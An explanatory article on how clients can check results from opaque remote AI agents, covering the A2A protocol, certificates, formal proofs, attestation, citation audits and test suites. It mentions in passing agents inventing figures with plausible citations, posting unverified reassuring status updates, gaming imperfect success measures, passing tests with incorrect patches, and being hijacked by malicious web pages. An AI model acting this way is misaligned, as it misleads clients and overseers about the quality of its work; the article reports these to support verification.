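# Checking the work of opaque remote AI agents from the results they return

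## What does a client see of the work a remote agent does?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser, a database or a code interpreter. Companies now sell the work of such agents as a service. The *client*, who may be a person or another agent acting for a person, sends a job over the internet. The *remote agent* does the job on machines run by the *vendor*, the organisation that operates the agent and is commercially responsible for it. The agent then returns a finished file, the *artifact*, such as a text, a table or a software patch. A remote agent is *opaque* when the client cannot inspect its model, its tools, its memory or the steps it took. The client must then decide whether to rely on the artifact with little other evidence.

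Suppose a firm thinking of selling heat pumps in a new country orders a market report from a vendor. The report includes a written assessment, 200 figures on sales, prices and market shares, each with a citation, and a script that recomputes the figures from the underlying data. It arrives within the hour and looks professional. The firm wants to know how many of the figures are right, and whether anything else happened during the work that it would object to.

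### One job, from card to artifact

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for handing such a job from one organisation's agent to another's. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it two months later to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 was frozen on March 12, 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Many clients order work through a website or a private interface instead, but A2A is the most convenient place to study the arrangement because its documentation lists, field by field, what passes between the two organisations.

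The client's software first fetches the vendor's Agent Card, a small file at a fixed path on the vendor's domain. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data objects, the card contains a name, a description, a version number, the organisation behind the agent, the addresses where it takes requests, the login it requires, and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, a description, some tags and perhaps a few example requests. For the heat-pump job, the client might find a skill called "market research" with a sample question about annual sales. Ghumare likens those examples to product copy, which seems fair.

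Next the client sends a *message* made of parts, each of them text, raw file contents, a link or structured data. The vendor's server usually responds by opening a *task*, a record with an identifier and a state, though it may reply to a small request without opening one. A task can be "submitted" or "working". It can pause because the remote agent needs more input or an authorisation. It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". A ninth value, "unspecified", covers an unknown state. By default the client's call waits until the task ends or pauses, so for a long research job the client asks the server to return immediately. The client then polls for the state, keeps a stream open, or registers an address where the server posts each change.

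Suppose the remote agent stops once to ask whether "sales" means units or revenue. The client answers, the task goes back to "working", and forty minutes later an *artifact* appears. It has an identifier, an optional name and description, and parts that hold the document, the data file and the script. The state then changes to "completed", which closes the task permanently, and any further message to it produces an error. None of the nine states records that the client has examined and accepted the work.

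### What stays on the vendor's side

The client now holds the card, the exchange of messages, a series of states and the artifact. It does not know which model did the work, which tools the agent called, what the agent had in memory or what plan it followed. The version 1 objects have no field for any of this. A vendor may include some of it in free-form metadata or agree with the client on a protocol extension, but the base protocol does not require this. The artifact need not record where its contents came from, and a vendor could replace the model behind a card without changing the card.

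The client doesn't see subcontractors either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a framework for handing work to agents, describes a chain in which A hires B and B hires C. A has no contract with C, and B may prefer that A never learns who C is. The heat-pump figures could come from an agent the client has never heard of.

The designers of A2A chose this opacity. An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, from 2025, lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities and exchanged information, without sharing their plans or how their tools work. One motive is interoperability, since two companies that build agents on different frameworks can agree on a format for jobs and results far more easily than on a format for everything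 in between. A team that runs A2A in production wrote for the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the protocol in August 2026: "You can't import a stranger's agent. You can only call it".

Vendors have their own reasons to hide how their agents work. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent's intermediate results can be trade secrets, and that a vendor that exposes its methods may lose its market position or reveal its weaknesses to attackers. They also describe clients who send a series of innocent-looking jobs to copy the vendor's instructions or its model's reasoning, which would be easier with a full view of the process. Privacy law also limits what a vendor can show when the work involves medical or personal data. Some of these reasons are self-serving, but none looks temporary, so the opacity will probably last.

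### Claims that look like evidence

Version 1.0 specified how a vendor signs its Agent Card. The vendor puts the card into a standard form and signs it with a private key, and the client fetches the matching public key to check the signature. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes this as "cryptographic identity verification". The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) makes the narrower claim that a valid signature shows nobody altered the card after the holder of the key signed it. The client must still establish whose key it is, because an impostor can sign an imitation card with the impostor's own key and the signature will pass the check.

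The check is still worth doing. Ghumare reports an attack called shadowing, in which a forged card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where the client sends its work. But a client that ties the key to a company it knows learns only who is responsible for the card. It doesn't learn whether that company's agent is good at market research, because the skills on a signed card are still the vendor's description of its own product.

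The vendor's server also sets the "completed" state, which Google Cloud's reference defines as meaning that the task "has finished successfully". It can do so without checking the result. In Ghumare's guide, the sample agent's code announces that work is under way, calls the agent, posts whatever the agent returns, and then posts "completed" with the text "Done!", with no check in between. Tomašev and colleagues objected in February 2026 that A2A accepts a completed task without further verification and has no standard slot for a cryptographic proof or a chain of signatures. They were writing before the freeze, but the version 1 objects in Google Cloud's reference also have no dedicated slot for a proof of the work. The paper proposes an extra field in which the client specifies beforehand what evidence will count, such as a signed log of software tests, with payment tied to that evidence.

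The same caution applies to anything the remote agent reports while it works. A status update can include a message, and a vendor can fill it with reassuring detail, such as "cross-checking figure 140 against the national statistics office". The client cannot tell whether any cross-checking took place. Even an honest vendor may mislead the client by passing on its model's written reasoning because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, a model's account of its thinking does not always match its internal processing.

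### How widely A2A is in use

The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that the number of organisations supporting the A2A protocol had grown in a year from more than 50 to more than 150, and that it was in production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. Microsoft and Amazon had built A2A into their cloud platforms. Later that month, Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support for the new version in the company's own agent framework. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), which announced the project's move to the Agentic AI Foundation in August, repeats the figure of 150. All these sources have a stake in the standard, and none gives the number of jobs done through it.

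Outside counts are much smaller. For *The A2A Standard* (2026), API Evangelist probed every host it could reach in its own catalogue. It found 65 organisations with an Agent Card, but a client following the standard could read only ten of those cards. API Evangelist generates its reports with AI, so the numbers warrant some caution. In the same month, an audit on the personal site veda.ng looked for cards on 28 large consumer and business domains and found none. It also reported about 14 million monthly downloads of A2A's Python package, against 328 million for the package of the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects agents to tools. Automated builds inflate both figures, so only the ratio is of much use.

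These counts miss private use, as the veda.ng audit acknowledges, because two firms with a contract can exchange cards behind a login, where crawlers can't see them. Most likely, A2A runs mainly inside companies and between companies that already know each other, and the open market, where an agent picks a stranger from a public card, hardly existed by the late summer of 2026. This matters for checking because a firm with a contract can negotiate for more than the protocol provides, while a client that finds a vendor through a public card gets only the protocol's minimum.

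### Outcome checks and process visibility

An *outcome check* is any check that uses the artifact and outside facts, but no record of how the artifact was made. The heat-pump firm does one when it opens a cited source and compares the number, or when it runs the script. *Process visibility* is access to the steps, tool calls or reasoning by which the remote agent made the artifact. Tomašev and colleagues place this distinction first in a five-axis taxonomy of monitoring. The last column of the table below applies it to the heat-pump job.

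| Axis | Lighter form | More intensive form | The client under plain A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Outcome: validate the final result | Process: track intermediate states, resources and method | The result, plus the states that the vendor reports |
| Observability | Indirect: infer progress from effects in a shared environment, such as changed files | Direct: ask for status or receive events | Direct |
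| Transparency | Black-box: inputs and outputs only | White-box: reasoning traces, decision logic, memory | Black-box |
| Privacy | The worker reveals its data and intermediate results | Cryptographic proof of correct work, without the data | Neither, unless the parties arrange it |
| Topology | Watch only the agent one hired | Rely on signed reports about that agent's subcontractors | Only the agent one hired |

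A client can monitor a task directly and still face a black box. Polling the task every second counts as direct monitoring, but each answer is another statement by the vendor, and polling more often does not make those statements more reliable.

The paper argues that process-level monitoring is essential when a task is long or critical, or when how it is done matters as much as the result. It offers no experimental evidence for this, so the claim is a design principle rather than a finding. However much of the process the client can see, the framework also requires what the paper calls contract-first decomposition, which means delegating a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely, and otherwise splitting it into smaller tasks until each outcome can be. Much of the market report can be split this way. A reader can check whether the script reproduces the figures and compare each figure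 with its source. The assessment of whether the country is worth entering, which may well be what the firm is mainly paying for, is harder to split into verifiable tasks.

### Error, shirking and the mistakes of a check

A remote agent's work can go wrong in two ways that the client doesn't see. The first is honest error, which benefits nobody, as when the agent reads a column in thousands as a column in millions. The second is hidden shirking or harm. The vendor might look up 120 of the figures and let the model invent the other 80 along with plausible citations, or someone might add a line to the script that copies the client's files to an outside server. Economists call the temptation to shirk *moral hazard*: a party takes less care when doing so saves it money or effort, someone else bears the loss, and nobody can observe the difference. A vendor on a fixed price faces this temptation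 because a cheaper model or a shorter search raises its profit. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to make matters worse, with agents skipping costly safety checks to win on price or speed.

It is less clear that the agent itself shirks in this sense. The same paper holds that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But developers train models on imperfect measures of success, and a model can learn to score well on the measure without doing what the developer wanted. An agent that has learned to produce reports that only look well sourced will do the same work as a shirker, though it has no motive to shirk. The client can't tell these cases apart because, as the paper also notes, opacity hides the difference between incompetence and malice.

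The difference still matters for how a client designs a check. Honest errors don't depend on which figures the client verifies, but a shirker who knows that the client always verifies the first twenty will get those twenty right.

Any check can err in two ways. It can pass wrong work, a *false acceptance*, which leaves the client relying on bad figures. It can also fail sound work, a *false rejection*, which deprives the client of a good report and an honest vendor of its fee. Making a check stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Clients can also reject sound work on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues list false complaints, made to ruin a competitor's reputation, among the threats to a market of agents.

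How much a pass is worth depends on more than the check. Let *w* be the share of artifacts that arrive wrong, *a* the chance that the check passes a wrong one, and *r* the chance that it fails a sound one. Then

share of accepted artifacts that are wrong = *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)).

In an invented but plausible example, the check misses 30% of wrong artifacts and fails 5% of sound ones. If one artifact in ten arrives wrong, about 3.4% of the accepted ones are wrong. If half arrive wrong, 24% of the accepted ones are. A client that knows nothing about the vendor does not know *w*, the share of artifacts that arrive wrong. It may not know *a*, the share of wrong artifacts the check misses, either, because the check can miss far more of the work that someone has shaped to pass than of the honest mistakes it was measured on.

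Buyers ordinarily fill in these numbers from experience, but some bad purchases never come to light. A *credence good* is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. The customer learns that the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. The market report is partly a credence good. The firm finds out quickly whether the script runs, and with some effort it can check whether figure 140 matches its source. But it may never learn whether the remote agent searched widely or dropped three sources that pointed the other way, because if the heat pumps sell badly, the cause could be the report, the product or the weather. A vendor that does search widely will find it hard to charge for the extra work, because its report looks the same as one from a vendor that did not.

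## What evidence can an artifact carry with it?

A vendor that searched widely could charge for the extra work if its report carried evidence of the search. Reports can carry such evidence for some jobs. It has to convince a client that doesn't trust the vendor, so the agent's own account of its diligence isn't enough. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly reserve the word "verifiable" for work that a client can check by "evidence outside the model's own narrative".

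### Checking can be cheaper than finding

Someone who claims that a 600-digit number is not prime can prove it by providing two factors. Finding them may have taken years, but the client can multiply them in an instant. The factors are a *certificate*, which is extra data that is returned with a result and lets the client verify it with less work than redoing the computation.

Some results don't even need the extra data. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a check for the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers. A client that sent *A* and *B* to a vendor and got back a matrix *C*, supposedly their product, can test it as follows:

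1. After *C* arrives, draw a column *r* of *n* random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute *Br*, then multiply *A* by the result to get *A*(*Br*).
3. Compute *Cr*.
4. Accept if the two columns are equal, and reject otherwise.

The client never multiplies *A* by *B*. It only multiplies a matrix by a column, three times, at a cost of about 3*n*² multiplications.

For example, suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the vendor returns a *C* with 51 in place of 50. If the client draws *r* = (0, 1), then *Br* = (6, 8), *A*(*Br*) = (22, 50) and *Cr* = (22, 51), which exposes the error. If it draws (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the client misses the error, because the zero in *r* cancels the column that contains it. Of the four possible draws, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose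 the error.

The same upper bound holds for matrices of any size. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. The test misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. Entry *i* of *Dr* equals *d* times *r*ⱼ, plus terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, *r*ⱼ = 0 and *r*ⱼ = 1 give totals that differ by *d*, so at most one of them is zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2. With a fresh *r* each time, it passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For *n* = 10,000, 20 rounds take about six billion multiplications, compared with a trillion to compute the product again.

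The bound holds for every wrong *C*, even one a dishonest vendor designed to pass, as long as the vendor can't predict *r*. The client doesn't need to know how often or why the vendor errs. A correct product always passes in exact arithmetic, but with rounded decimals the client has to allow a small tolerance.

Other claims have no short certificate. If the remote agent reports that the new country has a rule on refrigerants, it can attach the rule, but it has nothing comparable to attach when it reports that no relevant document exists. The client could repeat the search, but a second failed search is only slightly better evidence than the first.

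In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no solution. The model had found published solutions that he had missed. Anyone could confirm each solution by reading it, but the claim that the problems had been unsolved depended on Bloom's knowledge of the literature.

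A client can sometimes replace an unlimited negative claim with a limited one, such as "No document in this archive on October 1 contains either of these words." The limited claim is much weaker, but anyone with access to the archive can test it again.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea of a certificate to software and called the result *proof-carrying code*. An operating system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier then sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The system works out from the program itself the exact logical statement that must hold for the program to be safe, then checks step by step that the proof establishes that statement. If someone alters the program on the way, the statement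 changes too, and the old proof either fails or still shows that the altered program is safe.

The supplier does the hard part, which is finding the proof. The operating system doesn't need to know who wrote the program. When Necula and Lee tried the method on small programs that pick out network traffic, the check took one to three milliseconds. But a program with a valid proof could still pick out the wrong traffic, because the policy concerned only safety.

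Mathematicians now do something similar with Lean, a programming language in which theorems and proofs are code and a small core program accepts or rejects every step. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results and released Lean proofs for all of them. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each result resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no uses of "sorry", the word an author can use in Lean to mark an unfinished step.

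OpenAI's next release, on October 6, was far larger and less complete. It contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, and followed from posing roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result used, on average, computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that some manuscripts came without a Lean proof. By late November about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with number theory and found that only one had formal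 verification.

Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised fourteen others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit caught the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Lean rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, so an error like this survives only where nobody has formalised the argument or where the formal proof differs from the written one.

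Human readers have to check the rest of the collection. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings when they appeared. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That seems right, since a computer could check those manuscripts, while specialists would need months or years to check the others.

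### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A client might ask for a list-sorting program with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement, because the client forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The difference between what a proof establishes and what the client wanted is the *specification gap*, and a better proof checker can't close it.

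OpenAI's best-known result has a related gap between its formal proof and its written one. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, which added about a fifth to the time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that they contain different arguments.

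They show how this can happen with a school-level example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The three mathematicians wrote a false proof of this, in which they factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². Lean accepted that proof, and a reader who took this as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

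The Navier–Stokes paper has a subtler mismatch. One written lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. A mathematician who uses the paper's sharper estimate is therefore relying on a result that the cited Lean theorem doesn't prove. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

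How much this matters depends on what the client ordered. A client who only wants to know whether the theorem holds needs the Lean file and a correct formal statement of the theorem. A client who wants an explanation, or a lemma to build on, needs the written paper, which the Lean file does not certify. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim is about arbitrary texts and does not rule out an expert settling what one particular theorem means.

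The best remedy is for the client to write the formal statement, or at least to read it and every definition it uses. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The client should also run Lean on its own machine and look for "sorry" and added axioms, since a supplier can prove anything from the right assumption.

None of this helps if the vendor withholds the artifact. On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof to itself while a committee of five physicists considered whether it was correct, so outsiders had only the announcement.

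### Proof that a program ran

Most jobs don't end in a theorem, but a vendor can instead try to prove how it computed the answer. One method is the *zk-SNARK*, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". The vendor translates a program's whole run into equations that link its inputs, intermediate values and outputs. It commits to those values cryptographically and sends a short proof that they satisfy the equations. The client checks the proof using a principle similar to Freivalds' test. The equations become polynomials, and two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. "Zero-knowledge" means that the client learns nothing about the hidden values except that they satisfy the equations, so the vendor can keep its model secret.

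Tomašev and colleagues suggest such proofs for jobs with sensitive data and write that they give the client certainty about the outcome, but this is true only of the property the proof covers. For a language model, the proof would show that a model with specific fixed weights produced a specific output from a specific input text. If the model invented the number 140 in the heat-pump report, the proof would still be valid, because the model did produce that number.

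Producing a cryptographic proof of a model's run also takes far more computation than the run itself. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Running the model takes roughly a second on the same kind of hardware. Later systems are faster, but an agent writing a market report may call a much larger model hundreds of times. Unless proving time falls by orders of magnitude relative to running time, these proofs suit small calculations within a job better than the whole job.

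*Hardware attestation* adds much less overhead. The vendor runs its program in a sealed area of a processor. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The client compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has reason to trust. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that the sealed mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

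With attestation, the client has to trust the manufacturer, and the hardware has to resist tampering by whoever holds it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) extracted attestation keys from fully updated servers by attaching a device that cost less than $1,000 to the memory. The attack requires physical access, which is some comfort to a cloud customer worried about outside hackers, but less to a client checking a vendor, because the vendor may own the machine. Even with perfect hardware, attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether its answer is right.

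### What a signature on the output adds

A signature on the artifact adds even less overhead and establishes less. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built a version in which the vendor's server, rather than the language model, computes a hash of each output and signs it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A client with the vendor's public key can then verify that this vendor released exactly these bytes. In a test with A2A agents on one machine, switching on all the evidence raised the mean time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. Liu and Yu stress that the signature doesn't show that the content can be trusted. If a malicious web page has hijacked the agent, the server will sign whatever the attacker made the agent write.

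Their design also covers subcontracting. Both companies sign each hand-over, so someone who steals a subcontractor's key can't forge a link to a company that never hired that subcontractor. The heat-pump firm can then learn who else worked on the report, if the vendor agrees to reveal it.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes an optional completion record in which the agent that did the work can enter a hash of the result, its cost and its "verification status". If the agent fills in that status itself, the entry is just another statement by the vendor, but it is signed, which makes it useful in a dispute. *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), a working draft for an internet standard, criticises existing agent protocols because they produce no evidence that would stop a party from later denying what it asserted. With a signed report, the firm can at least show what figure 140 was on the day of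 delivery.

### Citations and queries that the client can rerun

For most research work, a citation is the practical form of evidence for an agent to attach to its report. Until someone opens the cited page, the citation is only a claim that the page contains a certain fact. Checking takes a minute or two, even if the agent spent much longer finding the page. If the fact is there, the client knows that the source supports the report, but not whether the source is right or whether a better source disagrees.

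Several groups measured in 2025 how often the sources cited by AI systems support their statements. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues put 800 medical questions to seven models and had a language model compare each statement in the answers with its sources. Doctors independently assessed some of the results. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of the statements. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited AI search and "deep research" products, which write long reports with references, and found that between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du and colleagues tested such products on 100 research tasks and found that about 78% of citations were accurate for OpenAI's product, 81% for Google's and 90% for Perplexity's.

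The spread probably comes as much from differences in the questions and scoring as from differences between the products, and in all three studies a model did most of the judging. Vendors have since replaced the models that were tested, so the rates in late 2026 may be better. But even if 80% to 90% of citations supported their figures, a report with 200 citations would contain 20 to 40 that didn't. Some of those figures would still be correct but have the wrong link. If opening all 200 links is impractical, a client can open a random sample.

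A client can't check a number from a database by opening a source page, so it needs the query that produced the number. Eon, a cloud data company, found that this query is easily lost. Its assistant, Buzz, passes questions to specialist agents, about twenty of which run inside the same service. When three specialists had to run outside that service, Eon's engineers put them behind A2A. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, describes the loss of provenance, the record of where an answer came from, as the biggest gap the engineers met. It gives the example of the reply "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week". A colleague who receives that sentence can't tell which tasks the agent counted, what "succeeded" meant or how recent the data were.

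Eon's team wrote an A2A extension that sends a structured envelope, called DataContext, along with the text. It holds the query, the definitions behind it, the origin and freshness of the data, and any caveats. An agent announces such an extension in its Agent Card (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025, *A2A Extensions*). But the receiving software must already know how to read it, because A2A has no registry for looking up what an extension means. The team wants such a registry and plans to propose the envelope for wider use.

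Two colleagues can run the same query and get different, equally correct answers. At Eon, the meaning of "active customer" can vary by team and region, and the agent reads the data with the permissions of whoever asked. To rerun the work properly, a checker therefore needs the asker's role as well as the query.

Eon's arrangement is also favourable because the people who doubt an answer belong to the company that holds the data. The envelope is the remote agent's own description of what it did, and it becomes evidence only when somebody with access to the data reruns the query. A client that hired a vendor because the vendor subscribes to an expensive database can't rerun the query.

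### Splitting a job until every part can be checked

The *contract-first decomposition* of Tomašev and colleagues, which splits a job until the client can verify every part, depends on evidence of this sort. The splitting stops when each part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test, and the contract then pairs each requirement with its check. Software suits this well because the client can attach tests, though tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. The heat-pump report might divide like this:

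| Part of the report | Evidence the contract can require | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and market shares | The data and the script, for the client to rerun | Whether the data are right |
| A figure from a publication | A link, a saved copy and the exact passage | Whether the source is right, or a better one disagrees |
| A figure from a database | The query, its date and the definitions used | Whether the definitions suit the firm's question |
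| "No subsidy scheme applies" | A list of the registers searched, with the search terms | Schemes outside those registers |
| Advice to enter the market | The assumptions, each with its own evidence | Whether the advice weighs them sensibly |

The method works poorly for the last row, because checking each assumption separately doesn't check the judgment of how they weigh against each other. Tomašev and colleagues class open-ended research as hard to verify and say that it calls for highly trusted workers or expensive human oversight. Taken strictly, their rule would forbid a client from delegating such research at all. The rule is more useful for finding out which part of a job the client will have to take on trust.

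Splitting also costs money. The paper counts negotiation, contract-writing and verification as overhead, and concludes that clients should skip the procedure for jobs below a certain size. For a report that takes an agent an hour, a contract covering 200 figures could easily cost more than the report. To write the contract, the client also has to know what a good report contains, so the specification gap applies to the whole job too. If the firm forgets to ask about the price of electricity, every part can pass its check and the report will still be useless.

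Parts that look correct can also fail together. In OpenAI's October release, one sign error invalidated three manuscripts because two of them used a construction from the third. The heat-pump report could fail in the same way if the agent converted sixty prices with one wrong exchange rate. Each original price would match its source and the script would run without errors, but all sixty converted prices would be wrong. A contract can guard against this by requiring the vendor to list every input that more than one figure depends on, so the client can check those first.

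## If an agent's software patch passes the tests, is the code correct?

A client can attach tests to a software contract, and a computer can run them in minutes. A *test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, and a collection of tests is a *test suite*. Suppose the heat-pump firm's web shop has a bug: it charges shipping once per pump instead of once per order. The firm sends the code and a description of the bug to a vendor and gets back a *patch*, a file that lists the lines to change. The firm adds a test to its suite to check that an order for two pumps has only one shipping charge, and every test passes on the patched code.

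A patch that charges shipping once per order would produce this result, but so would a patch with a special rule for orders of exactly two pumps, which would still charge shipping three times on an order of three. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the test suite, whether or not it is correct.

### What a test suite samples

Unlike Freivalds' test, a test suite usually sets no upper limit on the chance of missing an error. A faulty line may affect one input in a billion, and developers choose the test inputs by hand, often before the patch exists. Passing 500 tests proves only that the program behaves as expected in those 500 cases. Covering every input requires a formal proof. A pass is still evidence that the patch is correct, since most faults affect more than one input, but its strength is unknown until someone measures it.

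The tests also have to run properly. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 studies of how researchers judge patches. In one of those studies, correcting the software that read the test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches. In an older benchmark of repairs to the PHP language, the patched program helped run its own tests.

Most of the measurements come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report or request and the code as it stood before a human developer changed it, but not the tests. The grader then runs tests that failed before the human's change and should now pass, along with *regression tests*, which passed before and should still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for fairness.

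*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that such a suite missed. One task asked for a change in how a program supplies a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The benchmark's tests used only a password that was already text, so twenty-five patches passed without converting the password to text. Those patches fail when someone sets a number as the password.

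### Would the project accept the patch?

Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. METR didn't tell the reviewers who had written each patch. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

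Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automated grader.

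The division assumes that whatever led the maintainers to refuse a third of the human patches affects AI patches equally. This assumption is reasonable but hard to check. The adjusted gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so some of the difference may reflect that reviewer's taste.

METR also notes that the reviewers worked on old issues without the automated checks they normally rely on, and that they may have recognised some of the human patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors revise their patches after reviewers comment. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects better instructions to remove many of the problems. A client can also send a patch back with comments.

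Nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026. The closest work is FrontierCode, a benchmark that Lu, Pan and colleagues presented in June in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). They work at Cognition, which sells its own coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and decided which faults would block a merge. A patch with any blocking fault scores zero, and the rest receive a weighted score for quality. On the 100 hardest tasks, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 on the same part of a revised version, according to LLM Reference. Newer models are evidently better at producing what maintainers want, but these scores don't measure how many test-passing patches a maintainer would still refuse.

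### Wrong code and unwelcome code

METR's reviewers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't fix the problem or contained bugs, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, for example, the main change was that many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and were refused only for poor code quality. The Decoder, reporting on the study, stressed that many refusals were for functional errors rather than style.

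One FrontierCode task shows how working code can still be unwelcome. The task was to have a single function print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output was the same, but if someone later changes where the function prints, only the first line will move. No test of the program's present behaviour can detect this, so a human or model has to read the code. A client that will maintain the code for ten years should care about this flaw, though one that only needs the shop to work until Christmas may not.

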